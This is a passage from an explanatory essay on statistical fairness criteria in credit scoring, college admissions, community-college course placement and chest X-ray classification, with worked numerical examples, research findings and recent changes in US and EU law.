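The common threshold costs the lender almost nothing, but among people who would not default, it makes Black people much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Under demographic parity, Black people who would not default are the most likely to qualify. Within each group, the equal opportunity threshold and the average equalized odds threshold both lie between the thresholds for maximum profit and demographic parity. Equal opportunity costs the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity.

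These percentages are more useful for illustrating the definitions than for estimating a real lender's losses. A person with a score of 620 had an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account, but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. The researchers used the broader measure because it shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly.

### Why equalized odds can require a lottery

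A lender can meet equal opportunity by moving each group's threshold until the true positive rates match. Equalized odds also requires the false positive rates to match, and moving a threshold changes both rates. If the score predicts default better in one group, the only thresholds that match both rates may be trivial ones, such as lending to everybody.

In the 2003 data, the score predicted default best for white people. Suppose that in a group the score predicts less well, the lender's threshold approves 80% of people who would repay and 40% of people who would default. In the better-predicted group, the lender can choose among these thresholds:

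| Threshold in the better-predicted group | Approved, among people who would repay | Approved, among people who would default |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 65% | 10% |
| Medium | 80% | 20% |
| Lenient | 95% | 70% |
| Strict or lenient, by coin toss for each applicant | 80% | 40% |

The medium threshold satisfies equal opportunity, but only the coin toss satisfies equalized odds. With the coin toss, applicants above the strict threshold always get a loan, those below the lenient one never do, and those in between have a 50% chance.

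For every 1,000 people in the group who would repay, 75 with scores between the medium and strict thresholds lose the toss and are refused loans they would have gotten under the medium threshold. Another 75 who would repay, all with lower scores, get loans instead. The lender also approves 200 more of every 1,000 people in the group who would default. The worse-predicted group's rates stay the same, so nobody in that group gains.

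According to Hardt and colleagues, equalized odds forces the lender to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group that is hardest to predict. They found that equalized odds also made lending more cautious in the credit data, so people in every group who would not default had a slightly harder time getting a loan.

They think this expense gives the lender a strong incentive to improve its predictions, even when the worse-predicted group is small. But the incentive can work only if the lender is able to make better predictions for that group.

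### Which extra loans help the borrower

These profit figures leave out what happens to the borrowers. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a simple model in which repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the average change in score is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

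This is positive only when p is above 2/3. The lender needs a higher p. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even at p = 80%. The table covers both the borrower and the lender for a loan that earns the lender $100 if repaid and costs it $400 otherwise.

| Chance of repayment | Average change in borrower's score | Lender's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +$50 |
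| 80% | +30 | $0 |
| 75% | +18.75 | −$25 |
| Two in three | 0 | −$67 |
| 40% | −60 | −$200 |

A lender that maximizes profit refuses everyone whose chance of repaying is below 80%. If a fairness requirement leads it to lend to people whose chance is between two-thirds and 80%, those borrowers gain on average, but the lender loses money. Extra loans to people whose chance is below two-thirds hurt both borrower and lender on average.

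Whether the group as a whole benefits depends on how far down the lender goes. Take a group of 1,000 people, of whom 300 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 a 75% chance and 500 a 40% chance. If the lender starts with the best risks, the group's average score changes as follows:

- Lending to 30% of the group, which maximizes profit, raises the average by about 16 points.
- Lending to 50% raises it by 19.5 points, the most possible.
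- Lending to 70% raises it by 7.5 points, less than a lender that only wanted profit would have achieved.
- Lending to 90% lowers it by 4.5 points.

Demographic parity could require any of these approval rates, because the rate depends partly on the other group. Liu and colleagues proved that parity is more likely to overshoot when the disadvantaged group is small, because the lender then loses less by raising that group's approval rate than by lowering the majority's. They also proved that a lender maximizing profit never lowers a group's average score in this model if the lender needs better odds of repayment to break even than the borrower does.

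Equal opportunity is often more cautious than demographic parity, but it can lead a lender to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. This can happen when the group contains some very safe borrowers and many very risky ones. A common threshold may already approve nearly all of the group's members who would repay, a larger share of such borrowers than in the other group. The lender may then reduce approvals in the disadvantaged group to equalize the true positive rates. Demographic parity cannot have this effect on a group that starts with the lower approval rate.

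Liu and colleagues then ran a simulation on the same 2003 scores, with the Black group making up 18% of the population and the white group 82%. When a default cost the lender four times its profit from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity and profit maximization raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much as that profit, the lender needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even, and none of the rules lowered the Black group's average. A lender that cautious refuses many people who would benefit from a loan, so a fairness requirement can help more of them.

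The simulation shows that parity can backfire, but it is weak evidence that this would have happened in the actual loan market. It treats the chance of defaulting on any account as the chance of defaulting on the new loan. If lenders break even at a score of 620, where about 2% of new loans default, they need a 98% chance of repayment, while a borrower in the model still needs only a two-in-three chance of repaying to gain from the loan. Extra loans would then help borrowers across a much wider range of scores, and parity would have to expand lending much further before it did harm.

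The researchers also considered a lender that underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. This lender turns down people who would have been profitable borrowers, so a fairness requirement that raises approvals is more likely to help the group.

They suggest a more direct alternative, in which the lender raises the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. In the group of 1,000 above, the lender would approve 50% if it accepted earning $10,000 instead of $15,000. Like performance-based fairness, this approach ignores the other group's results, but it aims to improve the group's welfare instead of the accuracy of predictions about the group. It also needs a reliable estimate of how a loan affects the borrower.

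### What applicants want from a score

Liu and colleagues' model partly supports Blum and Lykouris's view that microloan applicants want accurate predictions, because it identifies loans that an applicant should not want. But it measures applicants' interests by their credit scores and assumes that being refused a loan has no effect on them.

Someone who needs a car to keep a job may reasonably want a loan even at a high risk of default. Suppose that having the money is worth as much to the applicant as 60 points on the credit score. The loan is then worth taking when

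225p − 150 + 60 > 0

which means a chance of repayment above 40% instead of 67%. If the lender breaks even at 80%, everyone between 40% and 80% would prefer a prediction that is too optimistic. Their interests resemble a defendant's. Liu and colleagues note that a version of their model could count the harm of refusal, which would suit cases where a refusal seriously damages a person's prospects.

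Many other applicants do want accuracy, because poor information leads lenders to refuse people who would repay. Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured this problem in *How Costly is Noise?* using credit records for 50 million Americans, linked to data on mortgages and people's backgrounds. Lenders observe repayment only on the loans they approve, so Blattner and Nelson judged rejected mortgage applicants by how they repaid other debts, such as car loans.

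They studied VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, and measured how often it ranked a future defaulter as riskier than someone who did not default. By this measure, the score was about 7% less predictive for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and about 9% less predictive for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones.

A less informative score hurts good applicants when their group's average is below the lender's threshold. Suppose the average chance of repayment in a group is 75%, the lender requires 82%, and an applicant's credit record suggests 90%. A sensible lender combines the two figures and relies more on the record when records are more informative:

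- With an informative record, the lender might give it 80% of the weight: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 75% = 87%, and the applicant gets the loan.
- With an uninformative record, it might give it 40%: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 75% = 81%, and the lender refuses.

Both estimates can be calibrated, but the second applicant loses because the lender knows too little about people with similar records. In a group whose average is above the threshold, the same uncertainty would help weak applicants.

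Blattner and Nelson estimated that the random error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. Using a model of the mortgage market, they predicted that if scores were equally precise for everyone, the gap in approval rates between minority and other applicants would shrink by about half. Nearly half of the additional minority approvals would come from lenders no longer rejecting applicants when lending to them made economic sense.

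This result strongly supports the view that a group can gain from being predicted well. About half of the gap would close without the lender having to aim for equal approval rates. The rest would remain, partly because the underlying risk of default differs between the groups. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including that lenders do not change their prices.

### Looking for a less discriminatory model

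A lender can also look for another model that serves its business equally well with a smaller gap between groups, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative. Such a model may exist because two models can be equally accurate overall while approving different people. For example, one might approve 100 minority applicants and another 130, with the same total number of loans and defaults.

Changing the thresholds on an existing score is unlikely to produce such an alternative. Hardt and colleagues calculated that equal opportunity would reduce the lender's profit by 7% and demographic parity would reduce it by 30%. A more promising alternative would use the applicants' information differently or use more of it.

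Blattner and Nelson tested the first approach by training separate models for each group and by giving some groups more weight during training. They used both a standard statistical method and more advanced machine learning, with hundreds of facts from people's credit reports. These changes did little to reduce the difference in accuracy between groups. Because the experiments looked at gaps in accuracy, they don't show whether an equally accurate model could have a smaller gap in approvals. Blattner and Nelson also cite a warning from Fuster and colleagues that machine learning can reduce overall approval rates for disadvantaged groups.

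The main problem was in the credit reports. Minority and low-income applicants more often have "thin files," which record only a few loans or a few years of borrowing. Differences in how much borrowing the files record, in past defaults and in the variety of accounts explained about half of the gap in accuracy. Much of the remaining gap was among people with no recorded default. The researchers attribute it to differences in how defaults are reported and in how predictable they are.

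If the benchmark contains only models trained on existing credit reports, the score could therefore pass Blum and Lykouris's witness test even while minority applicants are refused loans they would have repaid. Past refusals may even have caused the problem, since a person who cannot borrow has no chance to build a credit record. To help thin-file applicants, a lender probably needs new information about them, such as their history of rent payments.

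### The law in late 2026

For decades, American law gave lenders a reason to look for less discriminatory models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. From 1977, its main regulation, Regulation B, also recognized an "effects test," which lawyers call disparate impact. Under this test, a neutral practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, unless another practice could meet that need equally well with less disparity. For instance, an income requirement that excluded more women than men might still be legal if income was clearly related to creditworthiness.

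The effects test combined both kinds of fairness. As in balance-based fairness, a gap in outcomes between groups was grounds for examining a lending practice, but whether the practice passed depended on what an available alternative could achieve. The test did not require equal approval rates.

In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, proposed removing the test. It received about 64,500 comments and adopted the change as proposed, as the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) explains. In the final rule, published in April 2026, the bureau states that the Act does not authorize disparate-impact liability. It argues that the Act lacks the language about effects found in some other civil rights laws, and that the old test relied on congressional reports instead. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026.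 The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

Intentional discrimination remains illegal. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that this includes deliberately using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The CFPB indicated that lenders may keep monitoring their results by group.

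Statistics alone may not reveal such a stand-in. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases to show this. In one, the best score uses a feature that reveals a person's group but does not itself affect repayment, such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, the best score uses wealth or income, which differs between groups and directly affects repayment. The two cases produce the same pattern of scores, outcomes and group membership. To tell them apart, an investigator has to examine what information the lender used and why.

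The new rule also limits what lenders can do voluntarily. Regulation B used to let a for-profit lender create a special credit program for people who would otherwise probably be refused or offered worse terms, and the program could require members to share a characteristic such as race. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, that shared characteristic can no longer be race, color, national origin or sex. A lender that wanted to raise one racial group's average credit score, as Liu and colleagues proposed, could not use such a program to do it.

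The effects test survives in parts of American law. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and the CFPB's rule does not change that. But federal agencies have become less willing to bring such cases. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. New Jersey, by contrast, has issued its own disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association argues the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious decisions.

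Courts may still reject the CFPB's reading of the Act. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts asked a federal court to stop the changes. Rouzer (2026) sets out their case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the groups representing them. Their lawsuit was the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

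The European Union's AI Act focuses instead on how well a system works. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers must check their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. Their instructions to lenders must also describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific groups of people on whom lenders will use it. A developer might therefore have to disclose that a score is less accurate for low-income applicants, but the Act sets no maximum gap and does not require equal approval or error rates. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring.

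## College admissions and course placement

A selective college has a fixed number of seats, so it can admit one more applicant only by refusing another, whereas a lender that finds another good borrower can usually make another loan. Limited space matters much less in course placement. A college that assigns new students to remedial or regular math can put everyone who is ready into the regular course, and most students want whichever course suits them. Accurate predictions can therefore resolve most disputes about placement, but a college must still decide how to divide too few seats among its applicants.

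### The debate over fair tests

The main definitions of group fairness are older than machine learning. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited racial discrimination by most employers and by universities that receive federal money, and people soon asked whether hiring and college admissions tests violated it. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace how testing researchers responded with many of the definitions that computer scientists later proposed again.

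In 1968, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service published the first numerical definition of test bias. Under her definition, a test is biased for a group if it consistently predicts that group's later results too high or too low. Suppose students with a certain SAT score earn a college grade average of 2.8 overall. If Black students with that score average 3.0, the test predicts their grades too low, and a college that relies on it will refuse some Black applicants who would have done better than white applicants it admits. If Black and white students earn the same average grades at every score, the test is unbiased by this definition, even if far fewer Black students reach the high scores.

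This requirement is performance-based, like calibration within groups. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the grades may be biased too, perhaps more than the test.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that the fairness of a test depends on how a college uses it. No test predicts perfectly, so some people with low scores would have succeeded. If one group has lower scores than another, a single cut-off tends to give it a smaller share of the places than its share of the people who would succeed. Thorndike wanted colleges to set their cut-offs so that the following ratio is the same in every group:

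share of the group admitted ÷ share of the group that would succeed

If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, the shares admitted should also be in the ratio of 5 to 8.

In *Bias in Selection*, Cole proposed a different form of balance, in which people who would succeed have the same chance of a place whatever their group. Cole called this equal opportunity, the same name Hardt and colleagues used for the requirement more than 40 years later.

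Cole was concerned about groups whose results a test predicts poorly. If such a group's average is low, hardly anyone in it is predicted to reach the cut-off, just as good borrowers with little credit history can be refused loans. In one of Cole's hypothetical examples, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. A college that selects by predicted grades admits no minority applicants, although about 16 of them could have succeeded.

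Balance also affects admissions when the same prediction formula is accurate for both groups. Cole considered such a case, in which 31% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants would succeed. A single cut-off admits 4.5% of the minority applicants, Thorndike's rule admits 13.3%, and Cole's admits 16.4%.

### Ninety seats and 180 applicants

A simpler example shows who gains and who loses. Suppose that 90 people from group A and 90 from group B apply for 90 seats. An accurate score divides them into high scorers, who have an 80% chance of succeeding, and low scorers, who have a 20% chance. Group A has 60 high scorers and 30 low scorers, while group B has 30 high scorers and 60 low scorers. The expected number of people who would succeed if admitted is:

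- Group A: 60 × 80% + 30 × 20% = 54
- Group B: 30 × 80% + 60 × 20% = 36

A college with a single cut-off fills its seats with the 90 high scorers and can expect 72 of them to succeed. Group B then gets a third of the seats but includes 40% of the people who would succeed. Each of the other rules moves some seats from A to B.

| Rule | Seats for A | Seats for B | Expected successes | Share of A's would-be successes admitted | Share of B's would-be successes admitted |
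|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | 60 | 30 | 72 | 89% | 67% |
| Thorndike's rule | 54 | 36 | 68.4 | 80% | 70% |
| Cole's rule | 49.1 | 40.9 | 65.5 | 73% | 73% |
| Demographic parity | 45 | 45 | 63 | 67% | 75% |

Thorndike's rule divides the seats 54 to 36, in proportion to the people who would succeed. Under Cole's rule, the number of seats that move, x, has to satisfy

0.8 × (60 − x) ÷ 54 = (24 + 0.2x) ÷ 36

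which gives x = 10.9, an average that a college could reach over several years. Demographic parity moves 15 seats.

Group B's high scorers have seats under every rule, so none of them gains from balance. Each reassigned seat goes from a high scorer in A to a low scorer in B, which reduces the expected number of successes by 0.6. Since the college cannot tell one high scorer from another, it has to use a lottery to choose who loses a seat. Demographic parity takes seats from a quarter of A's high scorers and gives them to a quarter of B's low scorers. The 30 low scorers in A get no seats under any of the rules, although they are as likely to succeed as the low scorers in B who gain seats.

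The college can expect 3 of the 15 students whom demographic parity adds from group B to succeed, whereas 12 of the 15 students they replace would have succeeded. Among the 12 added students who do not succeed, those who drop out with debts may be worse off than if the college had refused them, like borrowers who default. Those who graduate with poor grades may still benefit from having a degree.

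The example has only two scores, so it exaggerates how much moving the first few seats reduces the expected number of successes. Real scores vary more smoothly. A college might replace an applicant just above its cut-off, who has a 52% chance of succeeding, with one just below it, who has a 48% chance. That lowers the expected number of successes by only 0.04, though the loss per seat grows as the college moves further from the cut-off.

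Equal opportunity can still noticeably lower the share of admitted students who would succeed. Cole compared it with a rule that requires the same minimum chance of success from everyone. In the hypothetical case where the difference was largest, the share fell from 88% to 81%. Cole considered this loss modest and recommended equal opportunity for many colleges and employers. The drop in the 90-seat example is about as large, from 80% to 73%.

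### Petersen and Novick's objection

Interest in the subject peaked in March 1976, when the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to it. In the lead article, Petersen and Novick examined what happens when a college applies each definition to the applicants it rejects as well as those it admits.

Thorndike's rule shares out admissions in proportion to the people who would succeed. A college could equally well share out rejections in proportion to the people who would not succeed. Petersen and Novick found that the two versions agree only in special circumstances: the groups must have equal base rates, or the college must admit as many people from each group as would succeed. The 90-seat example meets the second condition. If the college has only 45 seats, the versions disagree:

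- Sharing admissions 54 to 36 gives group A 27 seats and group B 18.
- Sharing the 135 rejections 36 to 54 means rejecting 54 people from A and 81 from B, which gives A 36 seats and B 9.

Cole's rule has the same problem with 45 seats. If applicants who would succeed have the same chance of a place in both groups, A gets 27 seats and B gets 18, but equalizing the chances of applicants who would not succeed reverses those numbers. A supporter of Cole can reply that applicants who would succeed have the stronger claim, but the college has to defend that judgment about what people deserve.

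Petersen and Novick also considered requiring that applicants who would succeed have the same chance of a seat in both groups, and that applicants who would not succeed do too. Researchers now call this equalized odds. Petersen and Novick rejected it, partly because they thought it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that it does not, and the 90-seat example is a counterexample. The base rates in that example are 60% and 40%, but Cole's rule gives a seat to 73% of the people who would succeed and 27% of those who would not, in both groups.

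According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Petersen and Novick's broader complaint was that such rules can permit the discrimination they are supposed to correct. One reason is that the rules compare rates without regard to which group has been disadvantaged. If group A in the example were the disadvantaged one, Thorndike's rule would take six seats from it. Petersen and Novick proposed that a college instead decide how much it values each possible result, including greater opportunity for disadvantaged people, and then choose the policy with the highest expected value.

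Richard Darlington showed in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions conflict unless the test is perfect or the groups' results do not differ. Matsui Smola and Smola treat such findings as forerunners of the theorems about criminal risk scores. Researchers had found no statistical way to choose among the numerical definitions of fair testing, and research on them nearly stopped after the 1976 issue.

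### Race as an input, and what the law allows

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) distinguish how a college predicts each applicant's success from how it uses the predictions. They argue that a preference for fairness should affect only how the college uses them, for instance by leading it to set different thresholds for different groups, and that the predictions should be as accurate as possible, even if that means using race as a predictor.

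They reason that however many seats a college gives a group, it does best by filling them with the group's most promising applicants, and a better ranking within the group helps it do so. Suppose that high school grades are more informative about applicants from group B than about those from group A. A predictor that uses group membership might then separate B's 60 low scorers into 10 with a 70% chance of succeeding and 50 with a 10% chance. The average is still 20%, but if the college moves six seats to B under Thorndike's rule, it can now choose six students with a 70% chance. The move then reduces expected successes by 0.6 instead of 3.6, and the added students are much more likely to do well.

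The researchers tested the idea on a federal survey that followed a nationally representative sample of American eighth graders from 1988 to 2000. They compared Black and non-Hispanic white students who had attended four-year colleges, and used high school grades, test scores and similar information to predict whether a student's college grade average would fall below 2.75. In simulated admissions decisions, using the predictor that included race produced an admitted class with better grades and more Black students than using the one that left race out.

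This is good evidence that hiding race from a predictor can harm the group meant to be protected. It doesn't show that including race always raises the number of Black students admitted, because in other data the extra information could lower their predicted grades. The same question arises about using race in medical risk scores. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues later restated the general argument in terms of welfare economics in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020).

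American colleges can no longer legally rank applicants with a score that uses race or set different admissions cut-offs for different races. In June 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court struck down the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which together cover public colleges and private colleges that receive federal money. These colleges may not give an applicant an advantage because of race.

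The Court allowed colleges to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, if the college treats it as evidence of the applicant's character or abilities. It warned them not to use essays to bring back the programs it had struck down. Colleges can still give weight to disadvantages such as low family income, so they could apply Thorndike's or Cole's rule to income groups. The ruling did not settle how far a college may adopt such criteria to increase racial diversity. In 2024 the Court declined to review a lower court's decision that let a selective public high school in Virginia keep a race-neutral admissions policy, which opponents said was meant to change the school's racial makeup.

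Employers had faced a similar restriction for decades. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began ranking each person who took its job test against only members of their own ethnic group. An employer who selected everyone above a given percentile would then take the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

### A trial of course placement

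Most American community colleges accept anyone who has finished high school, so applicants do not compete for seats. The important decision is whether a student starts in remedial or college-level courses. Remedial courses teach skills needed for college-level work, but students pay tuition for them and earn no credits toward a degree. A student who starts too low wastes time and money, and one who starts too high may fail. Since both mistakes hurt the student, placement seems well suited to performance-based fairness.

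Colleges usually place students with a multiple-choice test, most often the College Board's ACCUPLACER. In *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024) compared this with placement by algorithm in a trial of 12,526 students who entered seven community colleges in New York State between 2016 and 2018. For each college, they used earlier students' records to build simple formulas that predicted whether a new student would get at least a C in the first college-level math or English course. The formulas relied mainly on high school grades, placement test scores, diploma type and years since high school, and did not use race or sex.

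The test alone was a poor predictor, typically explaining less than 1% of the variation in who passed English and about 10% in math. High school grades typically explained another 10% in each subject.

Professors at each college chose the minimum chance of passing that a student needed to enter the college-level course. Bergman and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical college where the test places 40% of students in college-level English and 60% of those students pass. An algorithm that admits everyone with at least a 45% chance of passing could place 75% of students there and keep the same pass rate. The pass rate would be above 45% because most of the students placed have a much higher chance of passing than that. The professors in the trial generally chose minimums that they expected to keep pass rates at their past levels.

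The researchers then randomly assigned each student to placement by the test or by the algorithm. Neither students nor instructors knew which method was used. The table shows how much the algorithm raised each first-term result, as a share of all students in the comparison.

| Result in the first term | Math | English |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in the college-level course | +6.6 percentage points | +32 percentage points |
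| Enrolled in it | +2.6 | +14 |
| Passed it | +1.9 | +7 |

Students whom the algorithm placed attempted 1.1 (31%) fewer remedial credits on average and earned 0.56 more college credits. Those who needed placement in both subjects earned 1.3 more. Students in both arms of the trial passed just under two-thirds of the college credits they attempted. The gains lasted among the earliest students, whom researchers followed for two and a half years. Students saved about $150 each, while the system cost colleges about $40 more per student to run once it was in place.

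The algorithm moved some students into lower-level courses, including about 8% of those who took the math test, so it did not simply lower the standard for everyone. Students whom only the algorithm would have placed in the college-level course had higher pass rates there than students whom only the test would have placed in it, by 10 percentage points in math and 12 in English.

Better prediction also reduced some gaps between groups, although no rule required it. College-level placement rose in both English and math for Black, Hispanic and white students. Black students gained more than white students in English, but Hispanic students gained less than white students in math. Pass rates stayed similar across groups.

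At one college, Bergman and colleagues had enough data to compare students who would do equally well in the college-level course. Their measure averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, weighted by how many students would pass and fail. By this measure, the test made Black students at least 15 percentage points less likely than white students to enter college-level math. The algorithm reduced that gap to between 6 and 7 points, and the gap in English from about 21 points to less than 1. Part of the improvement may come from the algorithm placing more students in college-level courses, since the gap would disappear if every student were placed in them.

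The trial also exposed a problem with learning from past decisions. A college can see how a student does in a college-level course only if the student takes it. At the same college, Bergman and colleagues compared models that learned only from students whom the test would have placed in the college-level course with models that learned from the rest. In English, the restricted data raised the average squared error from 0.23 to 0.39. In math, it made almost no difference. Selective colleges have the same problem, because they never see the college grades of applicants they reject. Evidence like Cleary's that a score is accurate for a group's admitted students may not hold for the group's rejected applicants.

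Predicting who will pass is also different from predicting who will benefit. When the two methods disagreed about a student, the trial had in effect assigned the starting course at random. The researchers used these students to estimate which starting course would lead each person to earn more credits, and found that only about 10% of students in math and 6% in English would do better starting in a remedial course. A student with a 40% chance of passing may still be better off trying the college-level course. A formula that predicts passing perfectly could therefore hold back students who would gain from the harder course, just as a lender can refuse borrowers whom a loan would help. A college can avoid this by predicting each student's benefit instead, without taking anything away from another student.

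### What accurate prediction leaves open

In Blum and Lykouris's example of an honors class, a student wants a place only if she is qualified to succeed. The example works best when the school has room for every qualified student. When places run out, an accurate score does little for a qualified applicant who is turned away. A better rule for predicting a group's grades may only change which of its members get in.

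In the version of the example with 45 seats, there are 90 high scorers, each with an 80% chance of succeeding. The college can expect 36 successes however it divides the seats among them, whether Group B gets 9, 18 or 27. The scores therefore provide no basis for choosing one of these divisions over another. A selective college is in a similar position if it turns away many applicants who are about as promising as those it admits. Balance would reduce academic success very little at such a college, so an objection based on accuracy is weak there.

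Cole also argued for balance on the grounds that the college, not the applicant, chooses how to predict success and so should bear the consequences of a poor test. Equal opportunity places those consequences on the college, as lower success rates, and so gives it the same incentive to predict better that Hardt and colleagues had in mind for banks. The argument is weaker in the 90-seat example, where the score is equally informative for high scorers in A and B, and the applicants from A who lose their seats did not choose the test either.

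Diversity is even harder to include in a prediction about an individual, because its value depends on who else is in the class. A medical school might want doctors who will work in places that lack them, or a college might want students from different backgrounds to learn from one another. The tenth student from a rarely represented group may add more than the hundredth, and an estimate of one applicant's grades cannot capture that difference.

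Petersen and Novick's approach would require the college to state how much weight it gives such aims. Darlington had similarly proposed that colleges specify how much lower a minority applicant's grades could be with the applicant still equally desirable. In the 90-seat example, each replacement of a student from A by one from B lowers the expected number of successes by 0.6. If the college valued every replacement at more than 0.6 successes, it would keep replacing students until group A had no seats. Under a sensible policy, the college would therefore value each replacement less as B's share grows.

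Suppose the college considers the first replacement worth 0.9 of a success and each further one worth 0.05 less. The sixth is worth 0.65, more than the college expects to lose by making it, and the seventh is worth 0.6, exactly the expected loss. The college would move six seats, as under Thorndike's rule, and would be indifferent to moving a seventh. An applicant from A who lost a seat could then dispute the weight the college gave to diversity. If the college used Thorndike's rule alone, it would have to defend a ratio between groups instead.

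## Medical diagnosis: what equalizing error rates did to the models

A hospital can read one patient's X-ray correctly without misreading anyone else's, whereas a college that admits one applicant has one fewer place for the others. Almost every patient also wants an accurate reading. Forcing error rates to be equal is therefore harder to defend in diagnosis than in admissions, unless it improves the readings for the group that gets the worse ones. Researchers have tested whether it does, using chest X-rays and estimates of heart risk.

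### The chest X-ray experiment

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, compared ways of making X-ray models fairer. They used 376,206 images from 65,152 patients in Boston and 222,792 images from 64,427 patients at Stanford. Each model predicted one of three things: whether an image shows a fracture, a collapsed lung, or nothing abnormal (labeled "No Finding" in the datasets). The researchers compared patients by sex, race (white, Black and other) and age (in four bands).

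| Aim | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Minimizes the average error over all images |
| Accuracy | Data balancing | Shows the model images from smaller groups more often, so that every group has equal weight |
| Accuracy | Separate models | Trains one model for each group |
| Equalized odds | Adversarial training | A second model tries to guess a patient's group from the score, and the first learns to prevent this |
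| Equalized odds | MMDMatch | Penalizes any difference between groups in the spread of scores among patients with the same diagnosis |
| Equalized odds | MeanMatch | Penalizes differences in the average score of those patients |
| Equalized odds | FairALM | Treats equality as a constraint on the training problem |
| Worst-off group | GroupDRO | Keeps giving more weight to groups with higher error |
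| Worst-off group | ARL | A second model looks for images that are hard to classify and gives them more weight |
| Worst-off group | JTT | Trains one model, then trains another with more weight on the images that the first got wrong |

The results for No Finding in the Boston images were typical. In this task the model flags patients who look healthy, so a false positive is a sick patient whom the model wrongly clears.

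Every model did much worse for older patients. The comparison between Black and white patients was less clear. At the same threshold, the ordinary model wrongly cleared a larger share of sick Black patients than of sick white patients, but it also correctly cleared a larger share of healthy Black patients. The two groups did not differ significantly in calibration error or in how often the model ranked a healthy patient above a sick one.

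Unequal base rates could produce this pattern, as they did with criminal risk scores. The No Finding label applied to 44% of Black patients' images and 35% of white patients' images. If a model's scores reflect that difference, a single threshold will clear a larger share of Black patients, among both the healthy and the sick. The gap in error rates is then poor evidence that the model reads Black patients' images less well, but each sick patient it clears may still miss treatment.

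### What happened as the equality penalty grew

The researchers first chose each method's settings by how well the model ranked patients in the worst-predicted group. This favored penalties so weak that the equalized-odds methods left the gaps largely in place. They then increased the penalty step by step in three of those methods (adversarial training, MMDMatch and MeanMatch) to try to equalize error rates across racial groups.

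With no penalty, all three methods are the same as data balancing. With a large penalty, all three achieved equalized odds, but the models became much worse. They ranked patients less accurately in every group, and their scores no longer matched the observed frequencies. No setting of the penalty made the model better overall for any group. Whenever the penalty led the model to clear more of a group's healthy patients, the model also wrongly cleared more of that group's sick patients.

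The design of the penalties helps explain this. They measure how much the scores of patients with the same diagnosis differ between groups, and a model can reduce that difference by making its scores less informative. A model that gave every patient a score of 40% would satisfy equalized odds perfectly. Zhang and colleagues point out that none of these methods is explicitly designed to improve the predictions for any group.

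The X-ray experiment had a worse outcome than the example of the hospital that ignored a quarter of its majority patients' test results. The hospital's accuracy for minority patients stayed the same, but in the experiment, predictions also became less accurate for the groups that the penalty was supposed to help.

Other image classifiers have had the same problem. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe an analysis by Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed gaps in true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group. Part of that failure may have been avoidable, because the methods' developers measured error rates on the training images, which a large neural network can learn to classify almost perfectly. Those error rates are a poor predictor of how the model will treat new patients, so the developers could not reliably identify the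 fairer models.

A penalty can also have almost no effect. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) reports a test on software that reconstructs X-ray images before another model reads them. When the researchers increased an equalized-odds penalty, image quality stayed the same, but fairness showed only "slight variation without substantial improvement." A penalty therefore doesn't always cause leveling down, but this test gives no evidence that one can close the gaps without harm.

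### Helping the worst-predicted group

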